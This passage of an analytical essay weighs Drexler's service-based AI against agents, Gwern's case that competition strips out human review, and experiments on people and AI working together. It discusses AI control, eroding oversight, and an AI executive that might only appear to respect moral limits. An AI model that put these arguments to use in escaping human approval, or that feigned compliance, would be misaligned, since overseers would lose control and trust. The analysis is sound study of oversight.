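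This is compatible with his claim that the incentives to build AGI agents are weak. Weak incentives matter less as the cost of building one falls, and only one of the many groups with the necessary technology has to try. Most customers could still prefer services, so a few AGI agents would not end the tool period unless they took over.

Some reasons for building agents may have little to do with usefulness. Ngo thinks researchers will favour goal-directed systems because people are used to thinking about individuals with goals. In 2023, Drexler listed habit, institutional inertia, the temptation to think of AI as human, and bragging rights as reasons people might build agents. He considered them poor reasons to take such a risk, but researchers and companies could still act on them.

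Developers could also create an agent without intending to, because a group of connected services might begin to behave like one. Drexler says there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and describes AGI as a possible branch from the path of automated research. He thinks avoiding such accidental agents will take further study. He also considers it possible, or even likely, that someone will deliberately build a highly adaptable agent with an open-ended goal, such as making as much money as possible.

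Dai described a simple borderline case in which someone connects a planner to an executor and gives them internet access, so they can call on other services. Shah thought Drexler would not call this system an AGI agent, because nobody had trained the whole system towards one long-term goal and people could still inspect its plans. But if its user asked it to make money indefinitely, it would be an open-ended agent in practice.

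Even on Drexler's account, a world with no open-ended agents would depend on enforcing a ban. He gives reasons why most people might not want such agents, which would make a ban easier to enforce. But the ban would need a clear boundary between these agents and other AI systems, and he doesn't think the technology has one.

### Defending a world that contains agents

In his argument about world stability, Drexler considers superintelligent agents that do not share human values. He thinks they would not necessarily threaten everyone else, provided that people have prepared. The stability he defends does not require the tool period to continue.

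His reasoning depends on the difference between having a great ability and being the only one to have it. Bostrom uses "superpower" for an ability, such as hacking or strategic planning, in which one agent far exceeds the rest of the world combined, so only one agent at a time can have a particular superpower. A superintelligent agent might have several superpowers in a world without comparable AI but none in a world that already had superintelligent services.

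Drexler proposes preparing in stages. AI systems would first invent possible attacks and design defences against them, using simulations in which attackers are assumed to be very capable but defenders have far more resources. People would then build the defences and supply them well. They would use surveillance to estimate the most physical capability each untrusted group could have, and security services would block serious threats. He points out that some operating systems already come with mathematical proofs of security, so defenders need not always lose to a cleverer hacker.

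Crude defences might require harsh restrictions on what people could own or do. Drexler hopes that better designs would allow milder ones. He calls the plan an abstract sketch and leaves open how powerful groups with different interests would agree to it. These are large gaps, since surveillance good enough to control a superintelligent agent could also help a government control its citizens.

Dai asked where the time for this preparation would come from. As soon as services were good enough, someone could connect them into an agent or use them to design one. The chance to take over the world before the defences were ready might alone persuade people to build an agent quickly. Drexler's claim that agents offer little value as products does not address this incentive, because someone racing for power is not motivated by commercial value.

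Shah thought Drexler would reply that an agent would be only slightly more capable than the services around it, so no one would win by building one quickly. Dai found this hard to reconcile with the defence plan, because if agents had so little advantage, ordinary police and military defences in a world with AI services should be enough to control them.

The best explanation Dai could find for why agents would come much later than services was Drexler's view that AGI agents would take conceptual breakthroughs, while services could grow out of existing research. Shah offered some support for this view, saying that existing methods produced systems that planned over limited periods and that it was unclear how to make one that planned over very long periods. Dai asked why that problem would take longer to solve than the other problems in the way of comprehensive services. He thought most of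 Drexler's arguments showed that agents would not come before services, but not that they would come much later.

Shah shared Drexler's intuition that long-term planning was harder but could not fully explain it. He agreed with Dai that this was an important crux and that Drexler's arguments were not strong enough to convince everyone.

Dai's objection is about timing, because Drexler's plan works only if adequate defences can be built after the first superintelligent services appear and before the first dangerous agent does. Drexler doesn't estimate how long the defences would take or how long that gap would be, and the services would shorten both, since they could help to design defences or agents. A group that started work on an agent immediately could make the gap very short, while worldwide defences would require many governments and companies to act together. Dai's objection is therefore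 serious, though it is weaker if building an agent takes longer than connecting a few services.

### Foundation models and Drexler's second thoughts

In 2019, it was reasonable to picture developers training a separate system for each job. Developers now rely on foundation models, which they train on a very broad range of data and then adapt to particular tasks. One critic argued in 2023 that this shift changed the picture of AI services, even if the core of Drexler's model survived.

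The critic gave a hypothetical example in which automating one task from scratch costs $1 trillion. Automating 100 tasks would then cost $100 trillion, and companies would probably work through them slowly, starting with the most profitable. If instead a general model costs $999 billion and adapting it to each task costs another $1 billion, the first task still costs $1 trillion, but all 100 cost only about $1.1 trillion. Companies could then move quickly from automating almost nothing to automating almost everything.

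Developers would still have a reason to specialise their models, because large general models cost more to run. A company might shrink a model to translate documents but keep a very general one to do the work of a chief executive. But these services would often be built from the same foundation model, so a flaw in it could spread to systems across the economy. The critic also expected only a few firms to be able to afford the most advanced models, which might make AI development easier to control.

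This could lengthen or shorten the tool period. A few large developers would be easier to regulate than thousands of small ones, which would help enforced stability. But a sudden jump in automation would leave less time to learn from weaker systems. And if one general model can provide a hundred services, developers already have much of what they need to build a general agent.

When Drexler reviewed his report in 2023, he thought its abstract model still fitted reality quite well, although language models had developed very differently from what he had expected. He had imagined separate systems providing specialised services, but one general technology could translate, write code and answer medical questions. He argued that general ability made specialisation easier, since developers could adapt the same model to many focused roles.

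Some developments supported Drexler's argument. Language models had acquired broad knowledge without acting in the world, which strengthened his distinction between learning and doing. Developers were also using language models to produce training data for other models, an early example of AI being used to improve AI without a self-improving machine. He still knew of no persuasive argument that a single powerful agent would be more valuable than an equally capable group of task-focused systems, which he now called an "open agency".

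Drexler had argued in 2019 that AGI agents would be harder to build because one machine would have to contain so many different abilities. Language models showed that one system could contain them, and he accepted that this significantly weakened his argument, though not decisively. He also thought general agents might be easier to build than he had believed. A language model need not have goals of its own, but it can play a character who does, including one who plans to conquer the world. Drexler found this far from reassuring, but he still regarded misuse by people as the main threat.

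Drexler's view of incentives had changed less than his view of how hard agents are to build. In 2023 he still thought AI services reduced the value of AGI agents, but he also thought people would probably develop such agents, and that dangerous ones might emerge fairly easily. His review did not return to the plan for defending the world against them. If agents are easier to build than he thought in 2019, there is probably less time for that plan, and Dai's question about where the plan would come from is harder to answer.

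## Whether competition removes the human from the decision

Drexler thinks AI agents add little to what services already offer. Gwern takes almost the opposite view. He considers tool AI a highly unstable arrangement because people who use agents will outcompete people who use tools. He argues that agents are worth more because they act without waiting for a person, and that they also become more capable because they can choose their own data, experiments and computation.

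He counts any AI that acts on its own conclusions as an agent, which includes many systems Drexler would call services. A company could remove every approval step and still give its AI only bounded tasks. His economic argument therefore mainly counts against tool AI defined by human approval. It is also a theory about what competitors stand to gain, not evidence of what they have done.

### What waiting for a person costs

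Gwern first argues that customers want a job done, and an AI that only advises leaves part of it to them. Someone who asks for directions wants to arrive, preferably without driving. A trader wants profits, and even excellent advice is of little use when the price will last only a few microseconds.

It also leaves the customer as the slowest part of the process. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, speeding up one step helps less and less as the other steps take up more of the total time. If a person accounts for half the delay in a high-frequency trading system, even infinitely fast software could only double its speed. Gwern thinks no firm in that business can involve many people and stay profitable, and that this helps explain the disaster at the trading firm Knight Capital. With so few people involved, it can be hard to find a fault and step in before the losses mount.

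A hypothetical example shows how the pressure to drop human review grows as AI gets faster. Suppose a task takes a person 8 hours, while an AI does it in 10 minutes and a person then spends 50 minutes reviewing the result. The job is 8 times faster than before with the review, and would be 48 times faster without it. If a better AI needs only 1 minute and the review still takes 50, the job is about 9 times faster with the review and would be 480 times faster without it.

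| AI's working time | Speed-up with a 50-minute review | Speed-up without review | Gain from dropping the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 8 times | 48 times | 6 times |
| 1 minute | About 9 times | 480 times | 51 times |

Making the AI ten times faster barely helps the company that keeps its reviewer. The review takes 50 of the original 480 minutes, so the company can never work more than 9.6 times as fast as it originally did, however fast the AI becomes. Keeping the reviewer now means giving up much more speed, even though the reviewer is no slower than before. Gwern adds that the gain from replacing the person could become large enough to justify using an AI that is worse in many other ways.

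Reviewers may also be in short supply, as Grace remarks that humans may be slow and rare compared with AI. In the example, one AI that finishes a task every 10 minutes would keep five reviewers busy, and one that finishes every minute would need fifty. A company can fix a shortage by hiring, if it can find the people, but each review would still delay its task by 50 minutes. Gwern cites the US Air Force, which struggled to hire and keep enough pilots to oversee its drones. He saw signs that the workload was turning those who remained into rubber stamps.

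A member of Grace's reading group doubted that people would be either slow or rare. People can quickly do some things that might be hard for a machine, and the first human-level systems might need so much computing power that they would be expensive and scarce. This objection is reasonable for the early years of an expensive technology, but it is weaker in a field like trading, where software is already much faster than people.

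Faster reviews would also ease the pressure to drop them. If other AI systems picked out the doubtful parts of each result and cut the review to 5 minutes, the company with the 10-minute AI would work 32 times as fast as a person, and dropping the review would make it only one and a half times as fast as that. But with the 1-minute AI, dropping even this short review would make the company six times as fast. Reviewers would have to keep speeding up as the AI did, and at some point they would only be glancing at the work.

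Amdahl's law can also be a reason to keep the reviewer. If a factory needs 30 days to make a machine part, a 50-minute review of the design adds about 0.1% to the total time, so hardly anyone would gain by skipping it. Competition on speed therefore threatens human approval where the reviewer causes most of the delay, but much less where builders, patients or courts take months to do their part.

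### When a review pays for itself

A company also keeps reviewers because they catch mistakes. In the simplest case, a review catches every mistake, so it saves the chance of an error multiplied by what the error would cost. The review is worth paying for when that saving is greater than its own cost:

chance of error > cost of review ÷ cost of an error

To use invented figures again, a $50 review that could prevent a $1,000 error pays for itself only if the AI gets more than 5% of its tasks wrong. A $500 review that could prevent a $1 million error pays for itself if the error rate is above 0.05%, or one in 2,000 tasks. A company whose AI got 1% of its tasks wrong would stop reviewing tasks where an error costs $1,000 and keep reviewing those where it costs $1 million. As AI became more reliable, people would lose control of small decisions first and of large ones much later, if at all.

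Real reviewers miss some mistakes, and experiments can measure how many. If reviewers caught only half, both thresholds would double, to 10% and 0.1%. The cost of a review should also include whatever the company loses by waiting for it, which in trading may be far more than the reviewer's pay.

A reviewer can also spoil good work. Gwern's example is advanced chess, in which people compete with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later the programs did most of the playing, but people added a great deal by choosing among the suggested moves, and they no longer had to be grandmasters to do so. From around 2007, as the programs improved, players increasingly won because their human opponents made mistakes, including slips of the mouse, that a program could exploit. The human contribution shrank largely to preparing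 openings before the game.

In the $50 example, a reviewer who wrongly rejected one good result in every hundred, at a cost of $1,000 each time, would raise the threshold from 5% to about 6%. This small change matters more as the AI improves, because there are fewer mistakes to catch and more good results to reject wrongly. People who only approve the AI's work may also lose the skill to do it themselves, like drivers who always follow their GPS. Their reviews would then get worse as the AI improved, and both changes would make it more tempting to stop reviewing.

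Gwern makes a similar argument about airline pilots. He notes that human error now causes the overwhelming majority of accidents, and says it is unclear whether a pilot overseeing the autopilot makes a flight safer. This is weaker evidence than the chess example, because accident figures leave out the failures that pilots correct.

Careful companies also have reason to keep reviewers where mistakes are expensive, because very low error rates are hard to confirm. If an AI completes 1,000 tasks without a mistake, its true error rate could still be as high as 0.3% by the usual statistical standard, six times the threshold for the $1 million task. Few companies make 1,000 million-dollar decisions of the same kind, so showing that the reviewer was unnecessary could take a very long time.

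But a company may count only its own losses. If the $1 million mistake costs the company $10,000 and costs other people the rest, the error rate above which a $500 review is worth buying rises from 0.05% to 5%. The company would then not review an AI that makes mistakes 1% of the time, even though a review that caught every mistake would save the company and others a combined $9,500 per task on average, after paying for the review. Competition can therefore remove reviews whose total benefit far exceeds their cost. Making companies pay for the harm they cause would change the calculation, provided the rule also applied to their rivals.

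Gwern accepts that regulation, unusual situations and the fear of rare disasters, such as someone hacking a whole fleet of drones, may slow or stop the adoption of agents. He still expects people to prefer agents unless they are considerably worse than tools, and says "the pressure will always be there". But that pressure can last indefinitely without removing the human from the decision. In the calculations, it is very strong for quick, low-stakes and easily checked tasks, and fairly weak for slow, high-stakes decisions.

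### Fast tactics and slow strategy

Drexler divides decisions in much the same way. He agrees that competition will drive people to hand over decisions that AI makes better or faster, such as those in missile defence and financial trading. He doesn't think this will happen with strategy, where the stakes are higher, there is more time, and it is less clear what counts as a good result. An AI that can make an excellent strategic decision can also suggest several excellent options. A person who chooses among them gets most of the benefit of the AI's judgment and keeps control.

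Strategy sometimes calls for a very fast response, but people can choose the response in advance. Drexler points to US nuclear strategy, which planners have revised over decades and which includes swift, overwhelming counterstrikes. If nobody had planned for an event, a leader could make a quick, instinctive choice from a menu of options. Drexler thinks events that would call for an even faster change of strategy are likely to be rare, especially if leaders have had superintelligent advice beforehand.

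He therefore expects senior decision makers to keep their authority unless more powerful people remove them. Handing over decisions at higher levels would bring greater risks and smaller benefits. He also sees benefits in oversight. When engineers design something for people, part of the job is finding out what those people want, so leaving them out would produce worse designs.

Both calculations support him in the ordinary case. A week of thought adds about 0.2% to the length of a ten-year plan, and the plan's failure could easily be bad enough to justify the week. For his prediction about strategy to hold, leaders only have to notice that they would gain very little by giving up the decision, which doesn't require them to be especially wise or cautious.

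However, some fast decisions also have very high stakes. A faulty trading system can ruin a firm before anyone understands what has happened, and a mistake in missile defence could start a war. The potential damage is a reason to keep a person involved, even though that slows the decision. Drexler expects speed to matter more in such cases, so his argument leaves some very high-stakes decisions to AI.

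Small decisions can also add up to a strategic one. A general might approve a rule that lets AI-controlled weapons return fire at a border. The general has made the strategic choice, but whether a skirmish becomes a war may depend on a hundred rapid exchanges that nobody approved individually. Drexler suggests that human-approved strategies could allow great flexibility in extraordinary circumstances, but the more flexibility a strategy allows, the less human approval determines what happens.

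The approval sense of tool AI looks fragile here even if Drexler is right. Tactical decisions vastly outnumber strategic ones, so most consequential actions could take effect without human approval even if every president and chief executive kept their authority. The bounded-task sense would still apply, because a system that guides one missile or makes one trade has a task with an end.

His account of AI advice also raises a problem for his view of strategy. Like Grace, he thinks an adviser can search for good plans without searching for persuasive messages. But he warns that when developers compete for users, the most popular advisers may be those that give the most appealing advice, just as false news stories can attract the most attention. Competition could therefore leave a leader with the right to choose but make the decision worth less, because an adviser built to please would be steering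 it.

### Is an executive who always agrees still deciding?

In *Comments on CAIS*, Ngo imagines a company that drops its chief executive once the executive can no longer improve on the AI's work. A commenter who largely defended Drexler's model disagreed, arguing that people are cautious and will probably stay involved in nearly all important decisions at least until AI has helped with problems such as curing cancer and ending global poverty. In this view, the executive would use the AI much as people use Google Maps, following almost every instruction but checking that the route doesn't go down a closed road.

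The obvious objection to keeping human executives is that companies run entirely by AI would outcompete companies that have them. The commenter thought the advantage would be small, because the AI adviser would do most of the thinking and the executive would only need to check that the plan made sense, perhaps with help from other AI services.

Ngo answered that an executive like this would no longer be in charge in any useful sense. The AI would do as it liked while a person stood ready to stop it, much as a board of directors oversees a chief executive today. The commenter replied that people have a good deal of control over today's chief executives, at least compared with what they would have over a superintelligence pursuing a long-term goal.

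Ngo and the commenter also agreed that an AI chief executive would be risky. Ngo described chief executives as about the most single-minded maximisers among humans. They have clear measures of success, can take an enormous range of actions, and have to deal with surprises such as a hurricane hitting a factory. Since almost all of this work is thinking, advising a company on it is nearly as hard as running the company. He worried that if an AI did the job well, nobody would know whether it cared about moral limits or only found it useful to respect them for the time being. The commenter thought such an AI would still be very different from a machine that literally maximised one long-term goal.

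A human executive who would notice and refuse a bad proposal from the AI is still making decisions, even if 99 out of 100 proposals go through unchanged. An executive who would approve anything is not, but the two would have identical records as long as the AI's advice was good. A company could tell them apart by occasionally slipping in a proposal with a serious flaw.

The commenter is convincing about speed, since an hour of an executive's attention is a tiny part of a plan that takes years, but says less about quality. In advanced chess, human choices became a handicap because the programs chose better, and an executive's choices might become a handicap to a company in the same way. Drexler would presumably answer that strategy has no clear measure of success, so it is hard to prove that a veto was a mistake. This seems truer of governments than of companies, whose owners can compare profits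 and share prices, so if competition does remove people from strategic decisions, it will probably do so first in business.

### Whether acting makes AI more capable

Gwern gives more weight to his claim that agents will also be more intelligent. He offers a short proof that they can at least match tools. An agent can choose to only answer questions, and then it performs as well as a tool. Where other actions would help, it can take them and do better. He adds that this requires enough data for the agent to learn when action is useless, and enough time for it to benefit from its experiments.

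Choosing data is the easiest advantage to see. A program that learns to recognise animals from 99 photos of dogs and one of a cat will learn to answer "dog" every time, but if it can request more photos, it can correct the imbalance by requesting cats. In some simple problems, choosing the examples provably reduces the number needed to reach an error of ε from roughly 1/ε to roughly log(1/ε).

To see why, suppose a system is trying to find a hidden cutoff between 0 and 1, and each example reveals whether one number is above or below it. With random numbers, it would need about 1,000 examples to locate the cutoff to within 0.001. If it can pick the numbers, it needs only 10, because it can start at the midpoint and halve the remaining range each time.

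Agents can also create situations that no existing data contains. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, first learned to predict the moves in human games. It then played against itself, which took it from professional to superhuman level. Programs that learn only from human games can respond badly to moves so poor that no person would play them, because their training data doesn't include what happens next. Similarly, a collection of a robot arm's random movements would probably not include a successful grip to learn from.

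Systems can also perform better by managing their own computation. Some neural networks learn which parts of an input to focus on, or how long to work on a hard question before answering. Gwern treats these as actions, along with automated searches for better network designs, because each involves a choice by the system that affects its performance.

Counting choices made inside a network or during training as "actions" uses the word very broadly and weakens its connection with human approval. A network that gives more weight to some words in a sentence than to others does nothing a person would want to approve. AlphaGo improved by playing on simulated boards. Systems like these can make millions of choices in training and still only give advice once people use them.

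Drexler explains how people could stay in control of such research without slowing it down. He distinguishes participation (doing some of the work, which may delay it) from guidance (setting goals and judging results) and monitoring (watching for danger, with the ability to step in). People can guide and monitor from outside the fast cycle of experiments. He limits this argument to basic AI research.

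When the most useful experiments are in the real world, requiring human approval slows an AI's learning as well as its actions. An AI has to try drugs on patients to learn which one works, and show products to customers to learn what they will buy. A company that skipped approval would have a faster product now and a more capable one next year, so its lead could keep growing.

In one commercial example, YouTube replaced a recommendation system that predicted the next video with one that used reinforcement learning, a method that trains a system by rewarding good results. The work's lead author called it YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years, and said the new system took account of the later effects of its recommendations, so that it could "lead the users toward a different state". People still chose whether to watch each video, so the approval step remained. But YouTube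 had gained by making the system pursue a result, which made it less of a tool in the sense of AI without goals.

Gwern questions whether even Google Maps, Karnofsky's model of a tool, is still just a tool. He assumes Google constantly runs experiments on its users to increase traffic and advertising revenue. Many drivers follow the directions blindly, which changes road traffic and gives the software new data. He suggests its commercial setting may have turned it into a "secret agent", even though its designers meant to build a tool. If so, users have little control over the system as a whole, even though millions of them approve their own routes.

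### Barak's reply

The computer scientist Boaz Barak replied that tools and agents specialise, so they need not displace each other. He called the language models of the time "intelligence forklifts". Developers used about 99.9% of the computing power to train a model to predict text, then added a light adapter that turned it into a chatbot or another product. In his view, nearly all of the intelligence came from the text-prediction model, which takes no actions.

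His reason is that training a large model can involve trillions of small adjustments, and a developer could never make that many if the model had to act and wait for a reward each time. Learning to predict existing text avoids that delay. This is a good answer to Gwern's proof, which ignores how much data and computing power training takes. An agent might match any tool if it had unlimited amounts of both, but a developer with a fixed budget has to choose how to spend it. Gwern himself says that training agents can take much more computing power, and that their advantage appears at the limit.

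Barak's figure describes models like GPT-3.5, and the balance would shift if developers found it worthwhile to spend much more on learning from action. He also barely disputed the economic argument. He agreed that agents are useful and that people will build them, and he did not claim that a world restricted to tools would get the same economic benefits. He did not say that humans must always stay involved, and one of his examples was an agent that trades stocks, built by adding a few layers to GPT-4.

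Another commenter pointed out that a text predictor is very easy to turn into an agent, and that competition gives developers a reason to do it. Barak had already accepted that developers could make this change. If he is right about where the intelligence comes from, it would also cost little, because a company that has the predictor has already paid for nearly all of the agent. Tools could then remain the most important part of AI, and developers' largest expense, while the products built from them make more and more decisions without human approval.

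## Experiments on people using AI and AI working alone

A company has more reason to keep a person involved in a decision if the person improves the result. Researchers can test whether the person does by giving the same task to people alone, to AI alone, and to people who can use the AI. If people with AI do better than people without it, companies have a reason to adopt AI as a tool. But they have a reason to keep it as a tool only if people with AI also do better than AI alone, and by enough to justify paying for the person's time.

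This evidence is relevant to tool AI in the approval sense. Every AI in these studies had a bounded task, even when it worked alone, so even if AI alone did clearly better, that would not be evidence against Drexler's kind of tool AI.

### When a person makes the result worse

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Most of the experiments used older kinds of AI than today's chatbots. They measured different things, such as accuracy and quality, so the analysis expressed every difference in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary. On average, people using AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either people or AI alone, whichever did better.

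In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person saw the AI's suggestion and then made the final decision. When people were better at the task than the AI, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination performed 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone.

One group of experiments allows a close comparison between tasks, because they used the same screen layout, recruited from the same pool of people, and provided an AI that was right 73% of the time. In classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was four percentage points worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at judging when to trust it.

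Suppose the people and the AI made their mistakes on the hotel reviews independently. In 100 reviews, both would be right about 40 times, both would be wrong about 12 times, and they would disagree about 48 times. The AI would be right in about 33 of those 48 disagreements, or 69% of them, so people who always deferred to it would score 73. To beat that score, they would have to pick the right side in more than 33 of the disagreements. Their actual score of 69 implies that they did so only about 29 times.

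A person improves on the AI only if, when they disagree, the person's final choice is right more often than the AI's answer. If the AI's accuracy rose to 95% and people's stayed at 55%, people would have to settle more than 94% of disagreements correctly. Someone whose skill never changed could therefore go from improving an AI's decisions to making them worse, as human players did in advanced chess. The experiments fit this pattern, but they compared different tasks at one level of AI ability rather than following one task as AI improved.

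Physicians using GPT-4, a language model from 2023, also scored well below the model working alone. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 US physicians to work with or without GPT-4. Both groups could use their normal reference sources and had an hour to diagnose up to six cases based on real patients. Graders who did not know which group an answer came from scored both the reasoning and the final diagnosis. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone had a median of 92%.

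These physicians had access to a system that outperformed them but gained little or nothing from it. The trial did not test why. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a later review of AI in clinical reasoning, lists several possible explanations, including poor prompts and physicians dismissing correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions. Lack of practice may also have contributed. The researchers had refined their instructions to GPT-4, whereas 29 of the 50 physicians had never used a language model or used one less than once a month.

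The scores also make the case for removing the physician look stronger than it is. Clinicians had already selected and summarised the facts of each case, so GPT-4 did not have to question a patient or notice missing information in the notes. A wrong answer also could not harm a patient. Goh and colleagues warn against interpreting their trial as support for AI diagnosis without a physician's oversight.

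GPT-4 helped more when the question had no single right answer. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* describes a trial in which 92 physicians decided how to manage the patients in five cases. Those with GPT-4 scored higher than those with conventional resources alone. That comparison supports giving physicians an AI adviser, but doesn't show whether GPT-4 would have done as well without them.

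The AI in these experiments is old by the standards of 2026. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) found much the same pattern in 420 newer papers on generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. Only 54 experiments also tested the AI alone, and in those the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever was better, people alone or the AI alone. Excluding the most unusual experiments reduced this loss to 0.20.

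AI agents did nearly all the work for this second analysis, from finding the papers to extracting the numbers. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so mistakes may remain. The analysis also includes only peer-reviewed papers, and peer review is slow, so its results will lag behind the newest models.

In the newer research, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled separate parts of a task, which hints at how to avoid the loss. The 2024 analysis had found only three experiments of this kind, too few to settle the matter, and the newer finding is a correlation. Still, it suggests that part of the loss comes from asking a person to second-guess a complete answer, as an approval step does.

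### What an expert's review costs

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of AI on office work from 44 occupations, looked at both the cost of review and the mistakes it might catch. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work. For 220 of the tasks, other experts compared the AI's work with a professional's without knowing which was which. They judged the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, to be as good as or better than the professional's 47.6% of the time.

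The researchers then estimated what would happen if an expert tried the AI first, reviewed its work, and did the whole task again if the work was not good enough:

expected time = AI's time + review time + (1 − AI's win rate) × expert's time

An expert took 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to review an AI's attempt. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and beat the expert 39% of the time. If the expert reviews GPT-5's attempt first and does the task themselves the other 61% of the time, the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. An expert using GPT-5 this way is only 1.12 times as fast as one working without it.

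| Model | Win rate against the expert | Speed-up with no review | Speed-up with one attempt, reviewed | Speed-up with repeated attempts, each reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 times | 0.87 times | 0.46 times |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 times | 1.08 times | 1.28 times |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 times | 1.12 times | 1.39 times |

Experts who used GPT-4o would have been slower than experts who worked alone, because they would have spent so long reviewing work they then had to redo. Running the AI and reviewing its work takes about 28% of the time an expert needs to do the task alone, so by the formula, trying the AI saves time only if its win rate is above about 28%. Better models have win rates well above that, but even if GPT-5 had won every time, an expert who reviewed all its work would have been only 3.6 times as fast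 as one working alone.

The review catches real problems. Experts re-examined a sample of the tasks GPT-5 had lost and most often rated its work acceptable but worse than the professional's. They rated roughly 29% of it bad or catastrophic, including about 3% catastrophic, meaning something like a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. Catastrophic failures made up fewer than 2 in every 100 pieces of work GPT-5 produced. The average review cost $86, so by the break-even rule, a reviewer who caught every catastrophe would be worth paying if each catastrophe cost more than roughly $5,000.

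These savings come from a calculation, and nobody timed experts working this way. The formula overstates how reliable review is, because it assumes that the reviewer always recognises bad work, although expert graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time. It also assumes that the expert starts again from nothing, when fixing one faulty table might be enough, so working with AI might be faster in practice than calculated.

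GDPval also leaves out some of what people contribute before the AI starts. Its instructions contain everything needed for the task, whereas at work someone often has to find out what the client wants and where the figures are. When the researchers cut the instructions to an average of 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse, largely because it struggled to work out the missing context.

### Work that AI rarely finishes alone

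AI had a much lower success rate on entire freelance projects. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects, including architectural plans, animated videos and data analysis. Freelancers had completed most of them for real clients, and the median project took 11.5 hours. AI agents received the same briefs and files and worked without human help. People then judged whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as no worse than the freelancer's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

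That score rose quickly. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that by mid-2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. Evaluators had judged only 218 of Fable 5's projects when the US government restricted access to the model. If it had failed all the others, it would still have scored 14.6%. But a client who accepted its projects without checking them would have received unsatisfactory work about five times out of six.

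The evaluators also tested whether AI could do the judging. It ranked the models in the right order but was far too generous, giving GPT-5.5 a score almost three times as high as people did. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a building, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was flawed. A judge had to open and inspect the 3D model to notice this, and AI agents are especially weak at using professional software in this way. People caught errors that an automated check would have let through, which makes it harder to relieve the pressure on human reviewers by having AI review the work, at least in fields like design.

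The index may be harder or easier than ordinary remote work. It leaves out projects that involve dealing with other people, which might be difficult for AI, but it also leaves out back-end software development, which AI might do well.

Newer models have the same difficulty with whole jobs. The research organisation Epoch AI tested AI on work its own staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra earned 65% of the available marks on average. Partly finished work still needs someone to finish it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including two even newer ones, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

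*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about detecting when the data given to a model has changed in character. Claude Opus 4.8 agents had six days, $3,000 worth of access to the model, and rented processors to answer each question. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as if they were reviewing for a conference.

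Apart from one software bug that the researchers had to fix, the agents did all of the engineering. The agents surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven colleagues who had made a prediction about this expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

Yet the original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent tried a few ways of detecting changed data and, when they failed, concluded that no method of that kind would work. The other had planned to explore different approaches for about 42 hours but settled on one after five. When its later experiments went badly, it made its claims more cautious instead of looking for a better idea.

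More criticism would probably not have saved the papers. The agents could consult a separate AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. It found many of the faults that the human graders later found, but it mixed them with minor complaints, and the agents treated them all as about equally important. The human graders also identified which faults were fatal.

If that is right, the timing of human approval matters. A researcher who checked in after five hours could have told the agent to try its other ideas, while one who saw only the finished paper could have done little except reject it. The experiment did not test this, because nobody guided the agents' research.

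Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the work, and they had spent months on their own answers to the same questions, while the agents had six days. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way when the researchers gave it one of the questions, so the failure is less likely to be peculiar to Opus 4.8. Neither model is among the strongest available now.

### Why the results disagree

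In autumn 2025, the best AI did as well as professionals on nearly half of GDPval's tasks but on only 2.5% of the freelance projects. The freelance projects were longer, averaging 29 hours compared with about seven for GDPval's tasks, and many required specialist design software. Graders also applied different standards. GDPval's experts chose the better of two pieces of work, which may both have been mediocre, while evaluators of the freelance projects judged whether a client would accept the AI's version.

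Task length also seems to matter within GDPval. AI won most often on tasks that took a professional less than two hours, and less often as tasks got longer. In the diagnosis trial, where AI alone did best, physicians completed each case in about nine minutes.

The two analyses by Vaccaro and colleagues also divide tasks into choosing between fixed options and creating something new. In the 2024 analysis, combining people and AI lowered results on decisions by 0.27 standard deviations and raised them on creative tasks by 0.19, though the gain on creative tasks could have been due to chance. In the 2026 analysis, AI alone was clearly better than people at decisions, while the two were about equal at creative work. Both analyses suggest that a human approver is more likely to worsen a decision than a piece of writing or design.

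The 2024 analysis found no clear effect from having the AI explain itself, while the 2026 analysis found that people gained more from AI that gave explanations. This may be because generative AI gives more useful explanations, but neither analysis can show this.

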